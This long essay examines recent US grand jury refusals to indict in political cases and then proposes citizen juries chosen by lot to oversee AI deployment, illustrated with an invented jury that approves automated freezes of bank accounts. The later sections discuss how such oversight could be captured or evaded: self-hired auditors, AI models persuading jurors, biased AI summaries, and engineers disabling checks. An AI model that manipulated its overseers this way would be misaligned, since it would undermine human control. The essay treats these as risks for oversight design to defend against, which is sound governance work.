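In August 2025 the Trump administration took control of Washington's police and sent in the National Guard. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney there, had told her office to bring the most serious charges it could. One defendant was Sydney Reid, who had been filming federal officers during an immigration arrest in July. Prosecutors said she struggled with the officers and cut an agent's hand by pushing it against a wall. They sought a felony assault charge with a maximum sentence of eight years, and grand jurors refused three times to indict her. Vance writes in *No Bill!* that no grand jury rejected any of her cases in her 25 years at the Justice Department.

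A magistrate judge had found probable cause against Reid five days before prosecutors reported the third refusal. Grand jurors don't give reasons, so we can't tell whether those in Reid's case saw the evidence differently or wanted more than probable cause before approving a felony charge over a scuffle.

Sean Dunn's case supports the second explanation more clearly. Dunn threw a sandwich at a federal officer and admitted it to the police. Since the facts were hardly in dispute, the jurors who refused to indict him probably objected to calling it a felony. Prosecutors then charged both Reid and Dunn with misdemeanours, which don't need a grand jury, and trial juries acquitted them.

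Some other refusals are harder to predict from the facts. A grand jury declined to indict Nathalie Jones, who, according to the government, had told Secret Service agents that she would kill the president if she had to. Another declined to indict Edward Dana, who had threatened the president while in police custody and told officers he was drunk.

### Letitia James and the people who could say no

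The people who handled the prosecution of Letitia James, New York's attorney general, had got their positions in several different ways. James had won a civil fraud case against Trump. In April 2025 Bill Pulte, a Trump ally who ran the federal housing finance agency, accused her of mortgage fraud. Prosecutors eventually alleged that she had promised a lender she would use a Virginia house as a second home, then rented it to a family and saved nearly $19,000. James denied wrongdoing.

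The table draws on Just Security and ABA Journal's *Grand jury refuses to reindict Letitia James in mortgage fraud case*.

| Who decided | How they were chosen | What they did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career prosecutors | Hired as permanent staff | Considered the case weak | The administration went ahead anyway |
| Erik Siebert, US attorney | Trump's own pick | Declined to charge James | Trump pushed him out in September 2025 |
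| Lindsey Halligan, his replacement | Appointed after working as Trump's personal lawyer | Presented the case herself | A judge ruled her appointment unlawful |
| Grand jury, 9 October | Lottery | Indicted James | Judge Cameron Currie dismissed the case on 24 November |
| Grand jury, 4 December | Lottery | Refused | Prosecutors tried again |
| Grand jury, 11 December | Lottery | Refused | The government pursued an appeal against Currie's ruling |

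Trump could remove Siebert for refusing to bring the case and install someone who would, but he could not do the same to the grand jurors. His administration could only take the case to other grand jurors, and in December it twice failed to get an indictment, even after bringing in a prosecutor from Missouri.

The first grand jury approved the charges against James, so the lottery didn't protect her at that stage. Currie, a judge with life tenure, dismissed the case because Halligan's appointment was unlawful, without ruling on the evidence. If the appointment had been lawful, James would probably have had to stand trial or persuade a judge to dismiss the case on other grounds. The December jurors may also have heard a different presentation or known more about the case from the news. The sequence is good evidence that grand jurors are harder to replace than a US attorney, but weaker evidence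 that they reliably reject a bad case.

Halligan also secured an indictment of James Comey, a former FBI director whom Trump wanted prosecuted. The grand jury approved two charges against him and rejected a third. A magistrate judge later found that a prosecutor had made "fundamental misstatements of the law" to those jurors. Currie dismissed Comey's case along with James's.

### Six lawmakers and a White House aide

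In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans or former national security officials, told service members in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump accused them of "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH", according to Axios' *Dems slam Trump admin after grand jury refuses to indict lawmakers*. Pirro's office tried to indict them, and on 10 February 2026 a Washington grand jury refused. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was also trying to reduce the rank of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. Hegseth didn't need a grand jury's approval for that, though Kelly challenged him in court.

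On 27 October 2026, a week before the midterm elections, another Washington grand jury declined to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a White House aide in Trump's first term. In 2022 she had told a congressional committee about his behaviour during the attack on the Capitol. Durkin Richer and Tucker (2026), in *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson*, report that Republican lawmakers had accused her of lying under oath. She had testified that Trump grabbed the steering wheel of his car when the Secret Service wouldn't take him to the Capitol. The driver later denied this but confirmed that Trump had insisted on going. Hutchinson had said at the time that she was repeating what an official told her, which would make a deliberate lie difficult to prove.

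Three days later, grand jurors in the same city refused to charge a person prosecutors accused of voting in two places in 2024. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026) relays two conflicting accounts of the case from The New York Times. In one, political appointees including Pirro pushed the case to satisfy Trump's demand for voter-fraud prosecutions. In the other, the case came from a list of double voters compiled by the city's elections board. If the second account is right, the jurors may have rejected an ordinary case supported by decent records.

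### The Broadview Six

A grand jury in Chicago also refused to indict, but prosecutors brought the case back to the same jurors until they agreed. On 26 September 2025 an immigration employee drove an SUV slowly through protesters outside a federal building in the suburb of Broadview. The crowd closed in and banged on the car, and somebody broke its windscreen wipers and scratched "PIG" into its side. Prosecutors wanted to charge six people, including local Democratic politicians and a candidate for Congress, with felony conspiracy to impede a federal agent.

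*'Crock of s—'* (Meisel, 2026) describes the transcripts of what followed. Sheri Mecklenburg, a prosecutor with almost 20 years' experience, had asked her superiors to let her wait for a particular grand jury, which had been sitting since June 2024 and had seen her many times. On 9 October she told the jurors that "you know me and you trust me", and that she never charged people unless she was "absolutely sure". Lawyers call this vouching, and prosecutors aren't allowed to do it because jurors should judge the evidence rather than the prosecutor's reputation. An FBI agent testified, but the driver didn't. One juror asked why the driver couldn't have stopped. The grand jury refused to indict.

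Mecklenburg came back a week later and told the same jurors that she hadn't explained the law well enough. One asked if she had any new facts, then called the case "a crock of s—". When that juror admitted they couldn't listen with an open mind, Mecklenburg sent them away. She also dismissed a juror who said they didn't think they could vote, then asked whether 16 jurors remained, the minimum needed to proceed. Under the federal rules, only a court can excuse a grand juror. Andrew Boutros, the US attorney in Chicago, later said he called off the session as soon as he learned of the dismissals.

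Removing two sceptics didn't bring Mecklenburg closer to the 12 votes she needed. It would have done so only if the court had replaced them with alternates. But the dismissals took both sceptics out of the discussion and showed the remaining jurors what could happen if they objected.

At the third session, on 23 October, Boutros spoke to the grand jury for about four minutes. According to an open letter from 111 former prosecutors, he asked whether the jurors were "struggling" with immigration cases. The former prosecutors thought this question implied that the jurors had done something wrong. Boutros has said he told the chief judge before appearing, according to *Rare release of usually secret grand jury transcripts in 'Broadview Six' case* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026). Mecklenburg then admitted talking to two jurors outside the room, which she knew she wasn't supposed to do.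 She said both had apologised to her for remarks they had made the week before. This time the grand jury indicted all six.

The jurors' long service probably made this easier. They had been chosen by lottery, but after 16 months they had a relationship with the prosecutor, who could appeal to their loyalty and make them feel they had let her down.

The defence lawyers spent months trying to get the full transcripts. In March 2026 prosecutors dropped all charges against two defendants. In April, on the day Judge April Perry called a hearing to ask for the unredacted transcripts, prosecutors said they would drop the felony conspiracy charge against the other four. That left only misdemeanours, which hadn't depended on the grand jury. Perry read the full transcripts in May, a few days before the trial. According to CBS News' *All charges dismissed against "Broadview Six"*, she told prosecutors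 in a closed hearing that she had "never seen the types of prosecutorial behavior before a grand jury" that the transcripts contained. She was also shocked by how much the prosecutors had blacked out of the version they first gave her.

On 21 May Boutros dropped the remaining charges permanently. He said no prosecutor had meant to mislead the judge, and that he hadn't known about the vouching or the private conversations until late April. Within minutes he defended the charges again, calling the crowd's behaviour "unacceptable in a civilized society". Perry told him this undercut his apology.

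### More than 1,000 other presentations

In July 2026 Boutros announced a review of more than 1,000 grand jury presentations by prosecutors in his district, some almost 20 years old (WDBO's *Sweeping review of grand jury presentations underway in Chicago following misconduct revelations* (2026)). Ten defendants in three other cases Mecklenburg handled have already had their charges dismissed. Boutros's office had earlier admitted to "divergent practices" over decades without saying what they were, according to Sidley's *U.S. Attorney's Office in Chicago Announces Reforms For Grand Jury Proceedings*.

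The review could find more vouching, because the transcripts record it. It is much less likely to find conversations in a lift or corridor. Those in the Broadview case came to light only because Mecklenburg mentioned them during a recorded session. The Justice Department is also reviewing its own lawyers, and Boutros himself spoke to the Broadview grand jury, so an outside reviewer would be more convincing.

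Judges have found similar problems elsewhere. In May 2026 a three-judge panel in Wyoming dismissed nine indictments because the US attorney had told grand jurors that defendants were "murderers" and that indicting them "won't take long". Nobody knows how many of the tens of thousands of indictments in an ordinary year involve such behaviour, because defence lawyers rarely see grand jury transcripts.

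### Why the jurors refused

Weak cases explain many of the refusals. In 2016, federal prosecutors declined to charge about 25,500 suspects, more than 4,000 for every one grand jurors refused to indict. Earlier grand juries indicted nearly every suspect in large part because appointed officials had already rejected doubtful cases. If an administration overrules or replaces those officials, grand jurors will see cases that prosecutors used to reject. In Los Angeles, the US attorney reportedly overruled senior prosecutors' recommendations and told his staff to disregard the Justice Department's manual.

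Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) argues that the refusals reflect politically motivated cases with inadequate evidence. The acquittals of Reid and Dunn seem to support this, but their trial juries came from the same city as the grand juries, so a shared local bias could explain both the refusals and the acquittals. Better evidence comes from people outside the local jury pool. Siebert owed his job to Trump and still wouldn't charge James. In Los Angeles, prosecutors dropped at least eight felony cases after immigration officers gave false or misleading testimony.

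Local politics probably matters too. Washington, Chicago and Los Angeles all vote heavily Democratic, and a juror who dislikes Trump may be quicker to doubt his prosecutors. This can't be the whole explanation, since Washington was just as Democratic when its grand juries were approving almost every indictment. But jurors' politics could matter much more in a case involving Trump's critics than in an ordinary drug case. The Norfolk area, where a grand jury refused to recharge James, is more politically mixed, which makes bias a weaker explanation there. Refusals in strongly Republican districts would be a better test, if the cases were equally political.

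The administration has said little about why grand jurors refuse. Neither the White House nor Pirro's office immediately answered Axios's questions about the six lawmakers, and Pirro's office declined to comment on the double-voting case. In the James case, the government maintains that Halligan's appointment was lawful and that the original indictment should stand. Boutros has given the fullest defence of a tougher approach. He says his office had fallen to last place on virtually every measure, including indictments per prosecutor, and that bringing more cases discourages crime. An office that brings more cases will lose some, so a few refusals could just mean that it is less timid. This defence is more convincing for ordinary crime than for prosecutions the president has publicly demanded.

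Random selection still seems to have made a difference. Weak evidence alone doesn't produce a refusal, as the first James indictment shows. Jurors also have to be willing to refuse the prosecutor, who is the only lawyer in the room. Unlike Siebert, they had no job to lose by doing so. The record is consistent with jurors chosen by lot being independent enough to stop some politically driven cases, but the refusals could also reflect the jurors' politics.

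### Lesser charges, new attempts and subpoenas

A grand jury's refusal to indict gives people only limited protection. Prosecutors can charge a misdemeanour instead, as they did with Reid and Dunn, and the defendant then has to pay for a lawyer and wait for a trial. Police can also arrest people before any grand jury meets, so a defendant may already have spent days in jail by the time it refuses. In Washington, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that prosecutors had been holding people on local charges while deciding whether to bring federal ones. Over eight weeks in 2025, prosecutors there moved to dismiss 21% of the cases they had started with a criminal complaint, compared with 0.5% over the previous ten years.

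Prosecutors can also keep taking a case to new grand juries, which raises their overall chance of an indictment, or move an investigation to a district with friendlier jurors. Zelinsky and Reiser cite news reports that a senior Justice Department official told prosecutors to "simply impanel new grand juries" after a refusal. They argue that this defeats the purpose of the Fifth Amendment. A second attempt is easier to justify when prosecutors have found new evidence, but in the Broadview case they mostly offered the same jurors a new explanation.

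A federal grand jury in Washington refused on 26 September 2025 to indict Kevontae Stewart, whom prosecutors accused of illegally possessing a gun. Three days later, prosecutors brought the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia an indictment from a grand jury of the city's local court. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui refused to accept it. He wrote in *United States v. Stewart* (2025) that prosecutors had never before gone to a local grand jury after a federal one refused to indict, at least since electronic records began in 2005.

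Both panels consisted of ordinary citizens, but local grand juries in Washington sit for 25 days and consider a huge number of arrests, often hearing only one witness for each. Federal grand juries sit for a year and hear far fewer cases, so they have more time to question the evidence. The government argued that local law let either kind bring federal charges, and that Faruqui had no power to reject even a flawed indictment. In its *Request for Review of Judge Faruqui's Order* (2025), it asked the chief judge, James Boasberg, to overrule him. Boasberg allowed prosecutors to use local grand juries because of the city's special legal status. Prosecutors can now choose between two kinds of randomly selected panel, one of which has much less time for each case.

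Grand jurors also don't vote on most subpoenas that prosecutors issue in their name. By July 2026, courts had blocked or prosecutors had withdrawn at least 16 of these demands for documents or testimony. In March Boasberg cancelled two aimed at Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, after finding that the government was trying to force him to lower interest rates or resign. He wrote that the government had produced "essentially zero evidence to suspect Chair Powell of a crime". An investigation can put pressure on someone for months before any juror has a chance to refuse to indict, and until then the person has to rely on a judge.

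### Telling judges about refusals

Federal rules already require the foreperson, the juror who leads the panel, to report a refusal to indict to a magistrate judge if the suspect faces a pending charge. The duty doesn't apply when prosecutors go to a grand jury first, as they did with the six lawmakers. Prosecutors could then fail before one panel and try another without any judge knowing.

On 4 March 2026, after the lawmakers' case, Boasberg ordered that the court in Washington be notified when a grand jury refused to indict. He cited "consistency and transparency", according to Fox News. The court keeps the notices confidential unless a judge decides otherwise. The order was to last 120 days while the court considered a permanent rule, according to WHMI, a local radio station. Raw Story reported in November that Boasberg had asked grand jury forepersons to tell the court about every refusal.

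Since 4 May 2026, the federal court in Chicago has required a grand jury's refusal to indict to appear on the public record of the case, but only if a charge is already pending. Before the rule, as the law firm Sidley explains, prosecutors could try a second grand jury, switch to misdemeanours or drop the case without telling the defendant about the first refusal. The federal court in Massachusetts has also proposed a notice rule.

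In September 2026 CREW, a government ethics watchdog, asked the committee that drafts federal criminal rules to require notice of refusals nationwide. It also wants courts to publish anonymised totals, which would give researchers the proper count of refusals they now lack. To calculate a refusal rate, researchers would also need the number of cases presented to grand juries. Robert Weisberg, a law professor at Stanford, told Bloomberg Law that such notices could help Congress question a US attorney whose cases keep failing.

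Publishing every refusal would be unfair to people who were never charged, so confidential notices make sense when the suspect's name isn't already public. But filing a notice wouldn't have stopped the Broadview prosecutors from returning to the same jurors the following week. A stronger rule would require a judge's permission for a second presentation, normally granted only if prosecutors had important new evidence. The judge should also see the transcript of the first session, since Perry found the problems in the Broadview case only by reading what the prosecutors had said.

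## Citizens chosen by lot as overseers of AI

Federal prosecutors need a grand jury's approval to charge someone with a felony, but no company needs a citizen panel's approval to release a powerful AI model, and no agency needs it to have a model take over its officials' work. Many people want citizens chosen by lot to have a say over AI, but very few of them have described a panel that could stop a particular release or use. None of the trials of citizen panels so far has bound the company or government behind it.

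### Six levels of power

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) sort these arrangements by how much power the citizens get. Their "Democracy Levels" are based on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, but track how far power passes from a company or regulator to the public rather than from a driver to a computer.

| Level | What the citizens do | What the company or regulator still controls |
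|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Give advice | The question, and how to interpret the answer |
| 2 | Write a full decision that takes effect by default | A veto, under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Make a binding decision | Whether and when to ask |
| 4 | Make a binding decision whenever a set condition occurs | The condition and the subject |
| 5 | Also decide when and how to use such panels | Only what the checks and balances leave it |

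A panel is a checkpoint only from level 4 upwards. At level 3 a company must obey the panel, but it can avoid a refusal by never convening a panel. At level 4 an event such as the planned deployment of a model starts the process automatically.

Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the top level for everything. A company could put model releases at level 2, for example, and the rules it trains its models on at level 4. They also warn that a binding process can lock in a bad decision if its members are badly informed or outsiders can manipulate it. Each step up the scale gives factions more reason to manipulate the process, so one that worked well at level 1 may fail at level 4.

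### Advice on values

Most proposals for using lotteries in AI governance would stay at level 1. DemocracyNext argues that people chosen by lot "can and should shape" how companies develop and deploy AI, because which risks to accept is a political question as well as a technical one. It also says it has no active project on the subject.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has the most developed plans. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) describes a global assembly that the United Nations would commission to write a universal bill of rights for AI. Local assemblies would then turn the bill into policies for their own countries.

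By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be time for that. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposed starting with the chatbots that already reach about a billion people each. The chatbots would ask users what AI should do and never do, and turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace it. No court would enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but face some consequences for ignoring.

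The first stage is the easiest to capture, because the companies under discussion would collect and summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges this and cites an *Economist* investigation that found the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. She suggests having several models work together, so that their disagreements leave a record, but a few companies would still control all of them.

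Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, give a global assembly a more specific purpose in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They think that AI companies and governments would rather slow down together than race, but that each fears the others will cheat. Everyone therefore needs inspections and a witness whom all sides believe. Inspectors hired by the companies to check them against their own risk limits can't reassure a rival government, but an assembly independent of both companies and governments might.

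Such an assembly would still need a pool of candidates, and someone in each country would have to supply the names. If 100 seats followed world population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. A government that screened its list, as Chinese officials have screened lay assessors, could fill all its seats with people it considers reliable, even if the draw itself were fair.

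Other plans depend less on one assembly. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out five options for involving citizens in global decisions on AI, including regional panels that would contribute to scientific reports and summits. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, is pressing for citizen deliberation in the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Under these plans, governments would hear from citizens but still make the decisions themselves.

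### Setting limits and judging conduct

One argument made in 2026 separates four jobs that people often group together as AI governance: setting how much risk society will accept, working out what went wrong in a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and judging afterwards whether the institutions involved acted properly. Assemblies suit the first and last, which depend on values and can take months. The middle two need specialists within hours and may involve details that are dangerous to share, so assemblies are a poor fit for them. An assembly could instead decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency.

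This deals sensibly with the need for speed, but it lets officials declare the emergency. If they can also renew it, the limits will do little to stop a faction that already runs the government. A review also comes too late if the emergency measures were a way of seizing power, since the people under review could cancel it. Emergency powers would have to expire automatically after a few days, and a panel that hadn't seen the original request should decide whether to extend them.

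### Proposals closer to a veto

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, comes closest to giving a random panel sign-off power. He proposes a council of 100 Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms, that would pick three "constitutions", documents setting out the values and rules that a company trains its AI model to follow. AI companies, research groups and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The federal government would buy only models trained on one of the three. Companies could still release other models and sell them to everyone else, so the council's choices would restrict only federal purchases.

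The council would choose from submissions, some of them from the companies, after a three-month briefing written by experts from government and industry. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test the candidates and could ask the council to reconsider. Members would also be known targets for two years. If a faction had a 1% chance each week of reaching enough of them (the figure invented earlier for grand jurors), it would have about a 65% chance over the full term.

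Choosing three winners adds another weakness, because a company needs only one constitution that it likes. Frazier doesn't specify a voting rule, but suppose each member votes for one constitution and the top three win. Any constitution with 26 of the 100 votes is then certain to be chosen. A company whose supporters made up 20% of the pool would have practically no chance of a majority, but it would get 26 or more votes in about 9% of draws. Requiring a majority for each constitution would fix this.

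*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes randomly selected panels that would take a position on whether organisations may use a population's data. If a law required organisations to get a panel's consent before using the data, the panel would be a true checkpoint. *The Last Vote* (2025) calls for civil society and the people affected by language models to have binding authority over those models. If organised groups chose the representatives who exercised that authority, a faction could try to capture the groups.

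In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne proposes permanent juries for safety, the economy, rights and global resources, with another jury to settle conflicts between them. He says random selection protects the juries from capture, but he doesn't say how many votes a decision would need or what the juries could forbid.

Campaigners have asked for assemblies with more power but have given few details. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Pull the Plug, a British protest group, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, but expresses doubt that the assemblies would have much influence. After a march in London on 28 February 2026, a coalition called on the government to support binding assemblies "and implement their decisions" (MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026)).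 That would be at least level 3, but without a list of decisions that must wait for an assembly, ministers would still choose what to ask it.

### What companies and governments have tried

Most of the trials date from 2022 to 2024. TIME's *Audrey Tang* describes online "Alignment Assemblies" that Taiwan began with a policy group, the Collective Intelligence Project. The group also worked with OpenAI on a survey of a thousand Americans, according to a discussion published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. OpenAI separately paid ten teams to design ways of collecting public views. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of the company's reach.

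| Trial | Who took part | Subject | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, chosen at random from users | Harassment in virtual reality | Advice |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative | Principles for a chatbot | A research model, and later one clause in a product |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | How AI chatbots should behave | Advice |
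| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries | How they use AI and what they hope for | Information for the company |
| Brussels, autumn 2026 | About 65 residents | Responsible digital technology | Recommendations to the regional government |

Anthropic's 2023 trial had the most direct effect on a model. Landemore reports that the version trained on the public's principles was less biased in some areas than the standard version. But in January 2026 the company published a new constitution written by a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts. The public had no formal part in it. A level 1 process allows this because the company can decide each time whether to consult the public.

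The 2025 exercise was far larger, but its participants were customers answering an AI interviewer, not a random sample deliberating together. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, describes the Brussels assembly, which is a more conventional panel, though it covers digital technology in general. Canadian assemblies on online expression also went beyond AI. They recommended a regulator for digital services and more openness about decisions made by algorithms (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*).

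### The overseers already in place

Nearly all the people with formal power over AI companies are appointed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. But the company said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

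OpenAI has something closer to a checkpoint, a safety committee that can halt a model's release. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, which holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, appoints the committee. An earlier OpenAI board showed how weak formal power can be. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

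Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but its opinions on wider policy are only advice. Meta set up and funded the trust that pays for the board. The members are mostly lawyers, former politicians and leaders of large organisations, and Frazier thinks the board has no direct connection to Meta's users.

The newest overseers come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards among the accord's layers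 of oversight, and reports that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

The six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that hires its auditor chooses and pays it, and can replace it unless a contract or later rule prevents this. Gujarat's factories had the same power over their pollution auditors, and the remedy used there would also suit AI companies. The companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign qualified auditors by lot and have other auditors repeat some of their tests. This would probably be easier to introduce than a citizens' jury, and no one would have to learn the subject from scratch.

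OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. The body has no government supervisor. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that it is modeled on the American financial industry's self-regulator, which works only because a government agency supervises it.

Government overseers have a different weakness. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Days later he appointed Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, to a "Super Intelligence Force" that manages relations with the AI companies. Ferguson's agency was already investigating several of them. Since June the president has been able to dismiss the agency's commissioners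 at will, so a company that wanted lenient treatment would need to please only the president.

### Persuading a panel with AI

Random jurors would owe nothing to a company or a president, but they would know much less than an auditor, and AI gives factions a cheap way to influence jurors' beliefs. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in *Science* on short conversations with language models about political issues, involving nearly 77,000 British adults. The most persuasive setup moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade increased its influence much more than tailoring its arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

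Hause Lin and colleagues found smaller effects in a *Nature* paper the same year. Before the 2024 US presidential election, one model moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about ten points.

Jurors would normally hear an answer to the model's arguments and discuss them with other people, so the effect should be smaller in a courtroom and might fade, as the early shift in Finland's Covid panel did. But no one has run these persuasion tests on a jury with sign-off power, and the models have improved since the tests were done.

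The influence can also reach jurors outside the official briefing. Many jurors would use a chatbot made by a company whose model they were judging, and might ask it over dinner to explain a term. A judge can forbid this, as judges already do with internet searches, but a private conversation with a chatbot is hard to detect.

### How AI could help the jurors

Banning AI from the jury room also has a drawback, because a company's lawyers and engineers would still use it while jurors could not. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that AI could narrow the gap between experts and ordinary members by providing plain-language summaries, fact-checking, translation and explanations at different levels. A juror who is embarrassed to ask a basic question in front of 40 people could ask an AI privately, as many times as needed.

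Some of the best evidence that citizens could oversee AI comes from research on debate between models. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while two language models that had read it argued for opposite answers and quoted from the text. The judges got 88% right, compared with 60% for people who had no help. Jurors would be in a similar position if they had to assess a model from technical evidence they couldn't examine themselves. But somebody could check the answers in the story, whereas nobody may know whether a new model is safe.

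AI can also help members find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a system that drafts group statements from people's separate opinions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest advantage. But a checkpoint doesn't always need agreement, and a group statement shouldn't obscure a juror's good reason to refuse.

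Weinberg warns that if 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood, an AI summary may fold them into "community impact" or drop them. Systems that adapt the briefing to each person can also leave members with different sets of facts. Public bodies often lack the staff to check for these problems, so the supplier ends up controlling the tool. Weinberg would require suppliers to show, in independent tests, that their summaries keep minority views as well as summaries written by people do.

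Some people would go further and replace the panel with AI. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls dependence on sponsors and organising committees the major weakness of citizens' assemblies, and suggests that AI-generated summaries of public opinion may look more independent. But whoever builds or instructs the model becomes the organiser. A simulated panel also can't tell a judge or a reporter that somebody rigged the briefing, as real members can.

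### Speed and secret evidence

A jury can decide whether an agency may use an AI system, for what purpose and within what limits, much as a court can approve a search without directing each officer. The jury can't approve every action of a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour. Frazier similarly reserves democratic control for choices that don't have to be made in seconds.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because evidence about a model may reveal how to build a weapon or break into a bank. A security agency will say that its opponents could learn from a public hearing. American trial courts already deal with secret documents without requiring jurors to have security clearance. A judge can let the government substitute an unclassified summary if the defendant still gets a fair chance to respond. The same approach could work for AI, but the person who writes the summary can mislead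 the jurors, so an expert who answers to the other side would need to see the original.

### An illustration: a jury for automated account freezes

The following design and case are invented. Suppose a law requires a jury to approve any agency's use of an AI system to freeze people's bank accounts without an official examining each case. The treasury wants a system to freeze up to 5,000 accounts a day that it links to terrorism. Opposition groups fear that it will also freeze theirs.

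The lottery draws jurors from all adults in the country, so the treasury can't choose a friendly district. Independent auditors compare the list with the census. Officials publish the selection program and an anonymised list, then take the random seed from a later public lottery. Service is compulsory and paid. A judge with secure tenure decides who is excused, and neither side may remove jurors without a reason. The court withholds jurors' names and keeps identifying details out of public sessions, because language models have made people easier to find.

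Forty-five jurors hear the case, and the treasury needs 27 votes (60%) for approval. A faction with 30% of the pool would win approval about once in 34,000 draws if everyone else opposed it, and about 2% of the time if a fifth of the others honestly agreed with it. To block the system, the same faction would need 19 votes, which it would get about 5% of the time. Making approval harder than refusal is reasonable here because officials can still freeze accounts one by one.

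Both sides prepare their evidence before the draw. The jurors then have three weeks, and the request fails unless it gets 27 votes in that time. If a faction had a 1% chance each week of reaching enough jurors, an invented figure, its chance over the three weeks would be about 3%. An approval lasts a year and covers only the stated purpose and the tested version. After a refusal, the treasury can try again only with important new evidence and a judge's permission.

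The jurors hear the treasury's lawyers argue for the system and a public advocate with a guaranteed budget argue against it. The court draws technical testers from a list of qualified people with no ties to the supplier, and pays them. Both sides' experts see the secret material. Each side may also give the jurors an AI assistant from a company with no stake in the case. Every juror gets the same two assistants, and the court records their answers so that the other side can challenge them.

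The second assistant matters because a random draw can't correct a bias that affects every juror. If each juror had a 40% chance of voting yes after a fair hearing, the treasury would get its 27 votes about 0.5% of the time. If a single biased assistant raised that chance to 55%, the treasury would win about 30% of the time, without bribing or choosing any of the jurors.

In an emergency, the treasury could use the system for 72 hours within limits set beforehand, including a maximum number of accounts it could freeze. The freezes would then end automatically unless an official had examined them, and a different jury would review what had happened.

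The banks' own computers would reject any automated order without proof of a current approval. This is safer than a check inside the treasury's system, which the treasury's engineers could switch off. But a government that controlled the banks could get around it.

The treasury could also keep an official in the process and claim that it needs no jury. An official who approves 1,000 freezes in an eight-hour day spends about 29 seconds on each, so the law would have to define what counts as examining a case. Updates create a similar problem. If the supplier changed the model every week and each version needed a new jury, one system would require 52 juries and 2,340 jurors a year. Exempting minor updates would be more practical, but whoever decides which updates are minor would also be worth capturing.
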